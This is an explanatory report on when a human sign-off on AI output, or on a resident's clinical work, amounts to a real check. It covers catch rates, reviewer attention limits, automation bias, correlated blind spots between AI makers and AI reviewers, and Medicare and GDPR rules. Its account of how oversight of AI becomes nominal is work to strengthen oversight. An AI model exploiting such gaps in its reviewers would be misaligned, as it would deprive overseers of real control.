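# What makes a human sign-off on AI output a real check

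## What a sign-off is meant to do and how it fails

A human sign-off is a person's recorded approval, required before an output or action takes effect. Medicine has long relied on sign-offs, and they are now a common safeguard for artificial intelligence. The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before use (BMJ Future Health, 2026). But a person can approve an output without checking it.

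At a teaching hospital, a resident (a qualified doctor in specialist training) examines a patient overnight and writes a note with a diagnosis and a plan. The next day the attending, the fully trained doctor who supervises residents and answers for their patients' care, finds the note in a long queue and countersigns it without reading it. At a software company, an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, asks permission to run a command that deletes some files. The developer has granted a string of such requests since lunch (developers grant most of them) and clicks "approve" after reading half the command. The diagnosis may well be right and the command harmless, but nobody checked either, and the records look the same as they would after a careful review.

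### A test for a real check

A sign-off is a real check if the reviewer would probably have noticed and stopped the work had it been wrong. If the reviewer would have approved it anyway, the sign-off was nominal.

To pass this counterfactual test, a reviewer's decision must depend on the quality of the work, so that good work goes through and bad work does not. Stopping every error is not enough, because a reviewer who rejects everything does that too. The result also depends on the kind of error. An attending who reads the note closely may spot a dose ten times too high, but not a heart murmur that the resident failed to hear, because the note contains no trace of it. The check can also happen before the signing. If the attending examined the same patient at seven that morning and settled the plan then, the plan has already had a real check, and countersigning the note unread is a formality.

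How well a sign-off works is a matter of degree, and it can be measured by the catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer stops or corrects. Organisations more often know the change rate, the share of all outputs that reviewers alter or reject. A low change rate is hard to interpret because, as Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) point out in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, reviewers may approve most outputs unchanged either because the model is strong or because the review is ceremonial. They call it "fictional human oversight" when the reviewer has no practical capacity for independent judgement.

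Some failures don't show up in any single case, so a sign-off on individual outputs can't catch them. A system may treat one group of patients worse than another while each of its decisions looks defensible. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates real-time oversight, where someone corrects individual outputs, from systemic oversight, where someone watches for patterns over days or weeks and has the system retrained or redesigned. An approval step is real-time oversight, so even a very good reviewer at that step cannot replace someone who looks at results across many cases.

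### What else a signature is for

Catching errors is only one reason to collect signatures. A signature also confers legal authority, as when a pharmacist fills a prescription because a licensed person signed it. It supports billing, although Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, does not pay an attending physician on the basis of a countersignature alone. It identifies who is accountable for the result. In a teaching hospital, it can also be a chance to teach, when the attending reads a note late and tells the resident what was missing.

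A nominal sign-off can still confer legal authority and identify who will answer for the result, which helps to explain why it survives. A hospital that wants an authorised prescription and a name on the record gets both even if the clinician signs without reading. Under European data protection law, the clinician's formal role can work against the patient. The law gives people safeguards against decisions based solely on automated processing, but most clinical AI falls outside them because a clinician formally makes the decision. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization*, a 2026 article on the governance of clinical AI, makes the related point that a nominal checkpoint may satisfy the procedure while leaving the algorithm's influence largely unchanged.

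A sign-off may assign blame without producing a check. Gaube and colleagues warn of an "illusion of human control" where people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to prevent it. *Beyond Automation*, another 2026 article, objects to allocating responsibility simply by putting a human signature at the end of an algorithmic pathway. Yet liability might also give a reviewer a reason to check the output, and the wording on the form does not determine whether it will.

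In *Who's really in the loop?*, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) regard human review of medical AI as more "symbolic reassurance" than protection, partly because clinicians work under constraints that prevent them from seriously questioning an algorithm's output. That seems too strong as a general conclusion. If the constraints are the cause, reviewers working under different constraints might do better, and teaching hospitals have been varying those constraints for decades.

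### Supervision in teaching hospitals

Residents have finished medical school but are still learning a specialty, and they do much of the hands-on work of a teaching hospital, especially at night. The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME) accredits their training programmes in the United States. Its *Common Program Requirements (Residency) including FAQs* (2026) make the attending physician "ultimately responsible" for the patient's care and give supervision two aims, to treat patients safely now and to train doctors who can later practise alone.

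The requirements recognise three levels of supervision. Under direct supervision, the supervising physician is in the room for the key parts of the encounter, or follows it live over a telecommunication link. Under indirect supervision, the supervisor is not watching but is immediately available for guidance and can step in to supervise directly. ACGME calls the lightest level "oversight": the supervisor is available to review the care and give feedback after the resident has delivered it. (Writers on AI use "human oversight" much more broadly, for any deliberate monitoring and intervention by people.)

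First-year residents must begin under direct supervision. After that, the programme matches the level of supervision to the resident's training and ability and to the complexity and urgency of the patient's condition. Supervisors must also supervise a resident long enough to judge how much authority to delegate. So a resident earns lighter review through assessed work, and may be reviewed more closely again on a harder case.

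Programmes must also set guidelines for when a resident has to contact the supervisor. ACGME's *Common Program Requirements (Residency) Tracked Changes Copy* (2026), a draft revision from September, keeps the three levels. It would put these guidelines into a programme-specific policy that includes how and when residents must report a change in a patient's condition. Hospitals also add their own rules for raising concerns. Cottage Health's *Resident Physician Supervision Policy*, last revised in 2024, lets a nurse who doubts a resident's orders take the concern to the next most senior resident, and so on up to the attending.

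The three levels describe where the supervisor is and when the supervisor can act, but not whether the supervisor checks the resident's work. An attending can stand at the bedside and think about something else, or agree by telephone to whatever the resident proposes. Review after the fact cannot stop an error before it reaches the patient, though it may still allow a correction in time and may prevent the same error with the next patient.

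Researchers who watched emergency and internal medicine teams in two Canadian teaching centres for 216 hours, and interviewed 65 of their members, published a typology of how supervisors oversee trainees in 2007. The base is routine oversight, in which supervisors monitor a trainee's work as planned in advance. If something worries the supervisor, they may move to responsive oversight and double-check or add to the trainee's work. If the situation exceeds the trainee's competence, the supervisor takes over through direct patient care. Supervisors also practise backstage oversight, which the trainee is not directly aware of.

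Responsive oversight needs a trigger, and routine oversight is one of the main places where a trigger can arise. An attending who skips the routine reading of a note loses the chance to catch an error on the page, and also the moment of unease that might have sent them to the patient. Backstage oversight makes it hard to judge supervision from signatures alone, because some real checking leaves no mark that the resident or an auditor would see.

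### The Libby Zion case

The death of Libby Zion, an 18-year-old student, in New York in 1984 made the supervision of residents a public issue. *The Lasting Legacy of a Case that was "Lost"* (Cohen, 2014) gives the fullest account among this report's sources; Cohen worked at the law firm that had represented the family. Zion came to the emergency room of New York Hospital late one evening in March with a high fever and severe agitation, and told the staff that she was taking Nardil, an antidepressant. Gregg Stone, a second-year resident, telephoned Raymond Sherman, an attending who had treated her before, and they agreed to admit her. Sherman stayed at home. Stone ordered Demerol, an opioid painkiller, to stop her shaking, although the drug reference kept at each nurses' station contained a warning that Demerol and Nardil together could kill. He then left to sleep. When the nurses reported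 that Zion was getting worse, a first-year resident who was looking after patients two floors away ordered a sedative and later restraints. Zion died at about 7:30 a.m.

Stone later said that Sherman had approved the Demerol by telephone, which Sherman denied. If Stone was right, the approval illustrates the problem, because a senior doctor agreed to the order from home, relying on a resident's account, without examining the patient that night. Otherwise, nobody reviewed the order. A grand jury declined to indict anyone, but its 1986 report found that no attending physician had examined the patient, according to *Zion v. New York Hospital*, an encyclopedia entry on the case.

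The civil trial's lesson is unclear. Defence witnesses argued that the dose was too small to have killed her, and the two sides disputed whether she had taken cocaine. The jury held Sherman, Stone and the first-year resident at fault over the Demerol, but found that Sherman had no duty to come in during the night and did not blame the hospital's training system.

New York State appointed a commission under the physician Bertrand Bell, which made recommendations on both supervision and working hours. People mostly remember the limit of 80 hours a week, which the state applied from 1989 and ACGME extended to the whole country in 2003. Bell himself asked why ACGME had endorsed "only the hour issue". A 2014 article on the Oxford University Press blog attributes the failures in Zion's care to inadequate supervision rather than fatigue, though the bodies that investigated at the time had pointed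 to both. According to Cohen, ACGME did not address the shortcomings in supervision until its 2011 revision. Part of the reason may be that a hospital can count the hours on a rota but can't learn much about supervision by counting countersignatures.

### Automation bias

Reviewers of machine output are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output against other evidence or without looking for any. A radiologist might drop a suspicion about a shadow on a scan because the software reports "normal", or never open the scan for the same reason. *The EU AI Act*, a 2026 compliance guide for healthcare facilities, distinguishes this from confirmation bias, in which clinicians favour the AI's conclusion when it matches their own first assessment and dismiss it when it does not. The distinction matters for design because an independent check, in which reviewers form a judgement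 before they see the machine's answer, should protect against automation bias but could leave confirmation bias untouched or even strengthen it.

Kasneci and Kasneci describe how the habit might grow. A system is right often enough to earn trust, each good result gives the user less reason to verify the next one, and serious failures are too rare to reverse the trend. They call the resulting gap between actual and warranted reliance "calibration debt". They illustrate this proposed mechanism with a schematic curve, not measurements. It would also apply to a trusted resident, although an attending can question the resident and watch them work.

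### Conditions that could make the difference

Four features of the reviewer's situation could plausibly determine the answer to the counterfactual question: time, access to the raw data, accountability and case volume. A reviewer can't find an error in a file they had no time to open. Access to the patient, scan, log or code itself matters because whoever made the mistake often wrote the summary too, and may have left out the fact that would expose it. Accountability matters if reviewers look harder when they expect to answer for what they miss. Case volume overlaps with time, but a reviewer with five minutes for every case may still be inattentive by the hundredth, especially if the previous ninety-nine were fine. Gaube and colleagues note that people are poorly suited to long stretches of passive monitoring, and that productivity targets can reward quick acceptance.

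Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen proposed a different set of four conditions in a 2026 commentary on medical AI. According to Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, clinicians need to know the system, have enough time to judge its output, have the authority to dispute its advice, and be able to intervene in practice. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* (Yu, 2026) cites the same commentary and lists the conditions in more technical terms as epistemic capacity, cognitive space, decisional authority and intervention effectiveness.

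Only time appears on both lists, though "cognitive space" suggests something broader than minutes, and a heavy caseload would use that up too. Knowledge of the system and access to raw data are easy to confuse. One doctor may know where an AI tool tends to fail but see only its one-line conclusion, while another has the whole scan on screen but doesn't know that the tool misses small bleeds. Either could approve an error. None of the commentary's four conditions corresponds to accountability. Authority and the ability to intervene concern the second half of the counterfactual test, whether a reviewer who has noticed an error can stop it.

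The framework of Gaube and colleagues, which came out of a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings, covers nearly all of this. It defines human oversight as deliberate activity to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task, and it judges effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. To monitor well, overseers must have the relevant information available, detect it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they must be capable of acting, and the intervention must be feasible in the circumstances. Raw data falls under availability, while time and volume affect detection most directly. Accountability is part of capability, which includes willingness to act and a sense of responsibility as well as skill and formal permission.

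A reviewer at an approval step has the formal power to block, since nothing happens until they agree, but that power can be hard to use in practice. A developer may have to justify every rejection to a manager with a deadline, and an attending physician who doubts a plan at two in the morning may have no intensive care bed to offer instead. Such reviewers may notice an error and sign anyway.

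## The arithmetic of a second check

A reviewer who notices an error and signs anyway lets it through just as surely as one who never opened the file. Three numbers are enough to count such failures. The error rate, e, is the share of outputs that are wrong before review. The reviewer stops a share c of these, the catch rate. The false-alarm rate, f, is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer rejects or alters anyway. As shares of all outputs,

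escaped errors = e(1 − c)

change rate = ec + (1 − e)f

Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 outputs and 1% of them are wrong. A careful reviewer catches 90% of the errors and objects to 0.5% of the correct outputs. That is 90 errors caught and about 50 mistaken objections, or about 140 objections in total. A careless reviewer catches 10% of the errors and objects to 1.3% of the correct outputs. That is 10 errors caught and about 129 mistaken objections, or about 139 in total. Both reviewers approve about 98.6% of the outputs, but the careless one lets 90 errors through and the careful one only 10.

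A manager who sees only approval rates can't tell these two people apart. The change rate does limit how many errors a reviewer can have caught, because each catch requires a change. If 1% of outputs are wrong and a reviewer changes only 0.2%, the catch rate is at most 20%. A very low change rate can therefore expose a nominal sign-off if the error rate is known, but no change rate can prove that a sign-off is real. Looking through the rejected outputs would reveal more, because about two thirds of the careful reviewer's changes fixed a real error, compared with one in fourteen of the careless reviewer's.

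Some AI output has an error rate that nobody knows or could know. Relins and Birks (2026) argue in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* that open-ended text has no settled standard of correctness. A summary may mislead by omission even if every statement in it is true. For such output, the formulas apply only to the kinds of error that an organisation has been able to define.

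### Where errors slip past

A reviewer stops an error only if it passes four steps: the error is visible in the material shown, and the reviewer attends to that part, recognises the error, and acts on it. If the pass rate at each step is measured only on errors that passed the step before, the catch rate is the product of the four rates. The values below are invented for illustration.

| Step | Share that clears it | Left of 100 errors | Depends mostly on |
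|---|---|---|---|
| Visible in what the reviewer sees | 0.6 | 60 | Access to raw data |
| Attended to | 0.5 | 30 | Time and case volume |
| Recognised as wrong | 0.8 | 24 | Competence |
| Acted on | 0.9 | about 22 | Authority and accountability |

Nearly four in five errors go uncaught, even though most of these shares seem respectable. Real catch rates can be about this low. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only a quarter to a third of the planted errors.

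The catch rate can never exceed the smallest of the four shares. Training the reviewer in the table to recognise every error they looked at would raise the catch rate only from 22% to 27%. Perfect attention would double it to 43%. Even a perfect reviewer would catch only 60% of errors, because the other 40% are not in the material.

Omissions are the hardest errors to spot. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), on AI in legal work, points out that a lawyer can look up a fabricated citation, but nothing in a draft points to a precedent that the AI missed. To find it, the lawyer has to redo the research. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through a range of AI checkers. The seven errors that every checker missed were all deletions.

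Radiologists who study missed cancers separate failures of attention from failures of recognition. *Radiological review of prior screening mammograms of screen-detected breast cancer* distinguishes misperception, where the radiologist does not see the lesion, from misinterpretation, where the radiologist sees it but does not find it suspicious enough to recall the patient. *Presenting segmented images in a rapid serial visual presentation stream* cites estimates that radiologists had never searched the relevant area in 24% to 36% of missed mammography targets. In the rest, they had presumably looked in the right area and still passed the case.

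*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of US food assistance payments, uses a shorter version of the same accounting. Its AI flags 80% of detectable errors and a human reviewer corrects 80% of the real errors flagged, so 64% of detectable errors are corrected. Where staff review only flagged cases, either perfect flagging or perfect correction brings 21 jurisdictions to the study's target, because each raises the share corrected to 80%. Neither improvement helps with errors the AI cannot detect.

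The four-step product holds by definition, so it cannot predict how the shares will change. The shares also affect one another. Giving a reviewer the full log instead of a summary makes more errors visible but, in the same total time, leaves less time for each page. Accountability is in the last row of the table, but a reviewer who expects to answer for a miss may also look harder from the start.

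### The time budget

A reviewer with 300 cases in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each, without breaks, to open the file, read it, decide and record the decision. If a proper check takes ten minutes, the reviewer can properly check only 48 cases. Even flawless checks on a random 48 would catch only 16% of the day's errors.

Spreading the time evenly may do somewhat better. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) borrows a formula from search theory. If an error is present, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − exp(−V/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find it. With κ at five minutes, the value in the paper's worked example, 96 seconds gives a 27% chance. A 90% chance takes about eleven and a half minutes per case, which would require more than seven reviewers for the same 300 cases. The formula assumes steady, undirected looking, and nobody fitted it to real reviewers,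 but it shows how much a quota can determine the catch rate before review begins.

Pressure can also change which cases get any attention. In the queueing model of *Queue & AI* (2026), a rise in high-risk drafts lengthens the backlog and makes the reviewer's attention scarcer. The reviewer then passes more medium-risk drafts unread, even though more of the work needs scrutiny. Users in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) also report checking less when they are in a hurry, when little is at stake or when they trust the AI. One of them said, "When I am rushing, I am more mindless."

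A minute of checking is also less effective late in a shift than at the start. Research on vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something that seldom happens, goes back to Norman Mackworth's experiments in the 1940s, and the basic finding is that people miss more of the rare events the longer they watch. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites the same decline in people who monitor systems that rarely fail.

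### When two checkers share a blind spot

If two reviewers each catch 80% of errors and fail independently, together they miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. But some errors are hard for everyone. Suppose each reviewer misses 5% of the easier half of the errors and 35% of the harder half, and they fail independently within each half. Each still misses 20% overall, but together they miss 6.25%, more than one and a half times as many. Two reviewers who read the same misleading summary do even worse, since neither can catch what the summary leaves out.

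In general, the joint miss rate equals the product of the two average miss rates plus the covariance of the miss rates, which measures how far they rise and fall together. In the example the covariance is 2.25 percentage points. The rule comes from older work on software reliability, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies it to AI models that write code and AI models that review it. Knight and Leveson collected 27 programs written independently to the same specification and found that they failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Models trained on the same data could share even more blind spots. Ghanem adds that a person who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of it either.

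The rule applies to a maker and a checker as well as to two checkers. Ghanem proposes dividing a reviewer's miss rate on the maker's own errors by their miss rate on errors from an independent source. A result of 1 means the maker and reviewer fail independently. Suppose a reviewer misses 10% of seeded faults (known errors placed among real cases as a test) but 30% of the errors the AI actually makes. The ratio is 3, so putting the seeded-fault result into e(1 − c) would give a third of the true number of escapes.

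A second check can still be worthwhile when it isn't fully independent of the first. The best single AI system in Litvak's test caught 71 of the 100 planted errors, and all the systems together caught 93. But Litvak did not count false alarms, and each added checker produces its own.

### Why reviewers miss rare errors

The catch rate also depends on how common errors are. In 2005 the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. As Wolfe explains in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, the team designed the images to share some of the ambiguity and overlap of medical and baggage X-rays. In this kind of task the image stays up until the viewer answers, so misses aren't caused by the image disappearing too soon. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when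 only 1% did. They also raised fewer false alarms when tools were rare.

Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) attributes it mainly to a shift in the decision criterion. People can tell targets from non-targets about as well as before, but they demand more evidence before they report one. In a leading account, they also have a threshold for giving up the search.

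In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal screening work of 14 hospital radiologists. They did this over nine months, slowly enough that cancers still made up only about 1% of cases. No radiologist reported recognising an inserted case as a test. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session of about three hours. These six missed 12% of the cancers, whereas all 14 together had missed 30% of them in the clinic. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

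The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than prevalence, because the laboratory readers knew they were in a study and that no patient's care depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues reply that motivation should, if anything, have been higher in the clinic. The experiment cannot isolate the effect of rarity, but few other experiments have measured expert misses in ordinary work against known answers.

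Results for other experts and tasks are mixed. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* describes a face-matching experiment in which people missed 25% of false identities when half of the pairs were mismatches and nearly 50% when a tenth were. A 2003 laboratory study of radiologists by David Gur and colleagues found no significant effect of prevalence on accuracy, but a later reanalysis found changes in the readers' confidence that would fit a shifted criterion. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no rise in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, possibly because the task was too easy.

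The strongest challenge came from Fleck and Mitroff's 2007 paper, *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*. They had 20 young adults search for tools that appeared in 50%, 10% or 2% of displays. Ten participants could not change their answers, and they missed 10%, 19% and 31% of the tools as the tools became rarer. The other ten could press a key to reverse their previous answer. They missed 4%, 10% and 10%, with no statistically significant effect of prevalence. Apparently many people had seen the tool just after answering "absent". Fleck and Mitroff doubted that this would explain misses in radiology, where readers spend 30 to 90 seconds on an image, compared with three seconds or less in their experiment. A developer clicking through an AI agent's permission requests may be closer to the experimental conditions, and a short chance to take back an approval might help there,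 if the action can wait.

Reviewers' knowledge of the error rate matters too. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, asked novices and medical professionals to pick out abnormal blood cells without telling them how common these were. Both groups became more reluctant to call a cell abnormal when abnormal cells were rare, but only if they learned after each answer whether it was right. Without that feedback, rarity had little or no effect. In some other tasks, people without feedback do the opposite and broaden their idea of the target, calling purple dots blue once blue dots become scarce. A reviewer who did the same would start objecting to trifles. Most reviewers of AI output get little feedback, but Lyu and colleagues note that people who already know targets are rare become more reluctant to report them even without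 it, and a reviewer who hears that the system is 99% accurate knows that errors are rare.

A newer explanation is that people get bored and their minds wander. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls and asked them after one trial in four whether their minds had wandered. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect. The task was an online letter search with targets in 10% or 50% of trials, so it is unclear how far the finding extends to skilled work.

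Obvious remedies have done badly. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe's group, including forcing people to answer more slowly and having two people search together. Only showing people bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and it also raised false alarms.

### What happens when the AI improves

If reviewers catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, a more accurate AI can make its reviewers worse at catching the errors that remain. Suppose a hospital tests its reviewers on a batch in which half of the outputs are wrong and finds that they catch 88% of the errors, as in the mammography laboratory. With an AI that errs 1% of the time, the hospital would expect 0.12% of outputs to be errors that the reviewers miss. If the catch rate in daily work is 70%, as in the clinic, the figure is 0.30%,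 two and a half times what the hospital expected.

Patients would usually still be better off with the more accurate AI. In Wolfe's 2005 experiment, participants missed a tool in 3.5% of all images when tools were common and in 0.3% when they were rare. More errors get past the reviewer only if the reviewer's miss rate grows by a larger factor than the AI's error rate shrinks, and in all the experiments above it grew by a much smaller factor.

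Very rare kinds of error may be an exception. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a baggage-screening game in which players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If those rates applied at the cut-offs themselves, an item in 1% of bags would be missed in 0.08% of all bags, and an item in 0.15% of bags would be missed in 0.11%. The comparison is crude, since both groups covered a range of frequencies, but at that extreme, making an error rarer might not reduce how often it gets through.

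A sensible reviewer would also let the catch rate fall as the AI improves. In Lijo's model, a worker knows the AI's error rate and stops checking when another minute of it would not be worthwhile. The errors the worker misses then make up the same share of all outputs however good the AI is, until it is so good that checking is not worthwhile at all. In the worked example, that share is 0.85%. If the AI's error rate drops from 8.5% to 1.7%, the worker's catch rate drops from 90% to 50%, so the only benefit is less time spent checking.

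A reviewer who overestimates the AI misses more errors. In the same model, a worker who still checks but believes the AI to be ten times more accurate than it is lets through ten times as many errors. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer that checked AI-written financial briefs. No wrong figure got through when the reviewer had the drafter's true error rate, but a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs when Lijo told it the rate was a tenth of the true one. Human reviewers may behave differently.

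A better AI can weaken the other steps as well. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation leaves people with the hardest tasks while their skills for those tasks fade from disuse. Reviewers would then recognise a smaller share of errors. A better AI also makes fewer mistakes that remind reviewers to pay attention. One participant in *Looks Fine to Me* recalled that an AI citing a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it" and prompted more checking.

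## What rules accept as a real review

Most rules about review concern things a payer or regulator can check, such as whether the reviewer was in the room, looked at the scan or wrote something specific in the record. No payer or regulator can observe whether the reviewer would have stopped an error that never occurred. Many of the rules exist because people had collected money or escaped a legal duty on the basis of a signature. The rules are therefore good evidence of how sign-offs become nominal, but weaker evidence of what catches errors, because their drafters mostly had other aims.

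### Presence at the key part

Medicare aims to avoid paying attending physicians for work they did not do. It already pays teaching hospitals separately for training residents, and that money covers the residents' time with patients. Under the *Guidelines for Teaching Physicians, Interns & Residents* (2024) from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, the attending must therefore either do the work or be physically present for its "critical or key" parts to be paid. The record must also show that the attending took part in managing the patient.

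The key part that the attending must be present for varies with the work. CMS's regulation, *Services Furnished by Physicians in Providers, Supervising Physicians in Teaching Settings*, allows a surgeon to miss the opening and closing of the surgical field but requires the surgeon to attend all the critical portions and stay immediately available for the rest. For an endoscopy, the attending must be there for the entire viewing. UTHealth's *Teaching Physician Attestations*, a medical school's guide for its own doctors, adds that watching on a monitor in another room does not count. The picture there may be just as good, so the reason is presumably that an attending in another room can't take over the endoscope. In psychiatry, though, the attending may watch through a one-way mirror or by video, probably because a second doctor in the room would change the session.

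For many services, the attending decides which part is key and so sets the scope of the review. The *Teaching Physician Guidelines FAQ* from the American College of Emergency Physicians (ACEP) quotes CMS's definition of a key portion as whatever part the teaching physician determines to be one. For ordinary visits, the regulation is stricter and requires the attending to be present for the portion that determines the level of service billed. But that may not be the portion where a resident is most likely to make a mistake.

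Medicare pays for some services by time, including critical care and psychotherapy. An attending physician can bill for a service of 20 to 30 minutes only if present for 20 to 30 minutes, and the resident's time alone with the patient does not count.

### Looking at the scan itself

Medicare can pay for a resident's overnight reading of a scan even if the attending was not present, but not if the attending only countersigns it. As ACEP explains, the attending must state that they personally reviewed both the image and the resident's interpretation, and must either agree with the interpretation or edit it. UTHealth's model sentence begins "I have personally reviewed the CT scan". Of all Medicare's rules, this one comes closest to requiring access to raw data and nothing else.

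An attending who adds the required sentence without opening the scan has made a false statement to obtain federal money, and the hospital's image viewer log may prove it. One who only countersigns has not clearly lied, because a countersignature alone makes no claim about the image.

The rule has gaps. If the attending's signature is the only one on the report, Medicare assumes that the attending read the image personally and requires no statement about it. The standard also depends on how the reading is billed, even though a mistake could harm the patient equally either way. When emergency doctors bill separately for reading an electrocardiogram, the record must show that the attending independently reviewed the tracing. When they use the reading only to support the complexity of the visit, a general statement of supervision is enough, as long as the attending performed the service or was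 present with the resident.

Medicare also restricts macros, which are prewritten passages that a doctor can insert into a medical record with a single command. Medicare allows a macro if the doctor adds it personally in a secured system, but the note must also describe what was specific to that patient on that day. If the resident and the attending both use only macros, the record is insufficient.

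That rule still lets the attending contribute only a macro of stock text if the resident writes a detailed note. Patient-specific wording is evidence of attention only because someone had to think about the patient to write it. Software that drafts notes from the chart weakens that evidence, since it can produce specific text about a patient no doctor has thought about.

### Limits on simultaneous work

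Medicare waives the presence requirement for some simple visits and instead limits attendings to supervising at most four residents at a time. Under this primary care exception, attendings in certain teaching clinics may bill for lower- and mid-level visits that residents with more than six months of training handle alone. The attending must be immediately available and have no other duties. During each visit or immediately after it, the attending must review the patient's history, examination findings, diagnosis, tests, and treatments with the resident. A newer resident may be one of the four, but the attending must then be in the room for the key parts of that resident's visits. Since May 2023, Medicare has not accepted the two most complex levels of office visit under the exception.

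The attending in such a clinic works mainly from the resident's account, so the attending will usually miss any examination finding that the resident missed. The other conditions limit the harm because the cases are simpler, the residents have some experience, and the review happens soon enough for the attending to go in and see the patient.

For anaesthesia, CMS allows a physician to direct at most four cases at once, and the physician may not do anything else that would interfere with directing them. For each patient, the physician must:

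- examine the patient beforehand and prescribe the anaesthesia plan
- take part personally in the most demanding stages, including putting the patient under and waking them where these apply
- make sure that qualified people do the rest
- check on the patient at frequent intervals
- remain physically present and available for emergencies
- provide the care needed afterwards.

The physician's check is independent because the examination and the plan come first. In the primary care clinic, however, the attending usually hears the resident's conclusion first.

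The limit is lower for anaesthetists who are teaching residents. Until 2010 they received the full fee only for one case. Since then Medicare has also paid them for two concurrent cases with residents. Surgeons have a similar limit. According to UTHealth, Medicare does not pay for more than two overlapping operations.

All these limits restrict how much a supervisor oversees at one time, and none sets a daily total. If four residents each see three patients an hour, the attending has twelve visits to review in that hour, or five minutes for each. The limits work only because trainees are slow. Four AI agents might produce hundreds of treatment plans in an afternoon, far more than four residents could, so a limit of four agents per reviewer would do little to reduce the number of approvals.

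### The federal audits of the 1990s

CMS's predecessor issued the presence rule in December 1995. That month the University of Pennsylvania agreed to pay about $30 million to settle federal claims over its doctors' Medicare bills, including bills for work that residents had done. The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services then began a national programme of audits called Physicians at Teaching Hospitals (PATH).

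The auditors compared past bills with patients' charts to check that the attending had been personally involved and that the chart supported the level of service billed. They did not accept a resident's note that the attending had only countersigned, so in effect they assumed the attending had not provided a service unless the chart documented it.

Teaching hospitals replied that the government was applying the new standard to old bills. Medicare's earlier guidance had been unclear, and some of the contractors who paid the claims had not told hospitals that the attending physician had to be physically present. Medical associations sued. In 1997 the inspector general narrowed the programme to hospitals whose contractors had given clear guidance in time.

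The evidence was also a problem, because a missing note does not prove that the attending was absent. An attending who corrected the resident's plan aloud at the bedside but wrote nothing would have failed the audit. The audit would also have passed someone who only glanced in from the doorway and then wrote a good paragraph. Years after the event, the auditors had little other evidence. But a hospital could pass the next audit by improving its notes, even if it did not improve its supervision.

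### What Medicare gave up in 2019

For years, Medicare's manual listed examples of acceptable and unacceptable notes by attending physicians. The unacceptable ones included a countersignature alone and signed notes that read "Seen and agree" or "Discussed with resident. Agree". According to the manual, such notes did not show whether the attending had been present, evaluated the patient or had any part in the plan.

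ACEP reports that CMS removed all its examples of acceptable and unacceptable documentation in an instruction dated 26 April 2019. Later that year, CMS decided to let residents, nurses and other team members write the note recording the attending's presence and participation. The attending only has to review, sign and date it. ACEP stresses that CMS changed who may document a service, not what the documentation must contain.

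The change saved time, since attendings no longer had to retype what was already in the chart. It may also have improved the evidence in some cases, because a nurse's record that the attending was in the room is more independent than the attending's own. A resident's record is less independent than a nurse's, because the attending assesses the resident's work. But the attending's own part in the record can again be only a signature and a date, as it was in the charts that auditors rejected in the 1990s. CMS did not relax every rule in this way. Under the 2022 edition of the regulation, when a physician directs several anaesthesia cases, that physician "alone" must document having met the conditions.

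Losing the examples probably matters less. They gave hospitals and auditors a shared list of empty phrases, but banning phrases mostly teaches people to use other ones. ACEP now offers a sample that is more informative than "Seen and agree" but just as easy to paste. In it, the doctor states that they saw the patient, performed the key portions of the service and discussed the care with the resident.

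### Solely automated decisions in EU law

European data protection law protects people when no human takes the decision, so courts and regulators have to settle how much human involvement is enough to remove that protection. According to Privacy Track's *Automated Individual Decision-Making*, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent.

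The word "solely" in Article 22 gives organisations a reason to add a nominal reviewer, which European data protection authorities tried to remove in guidelines finalised in 2018. The guidelines say that a token gesture does not count. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine on Uber to automated decisions under Article 22.

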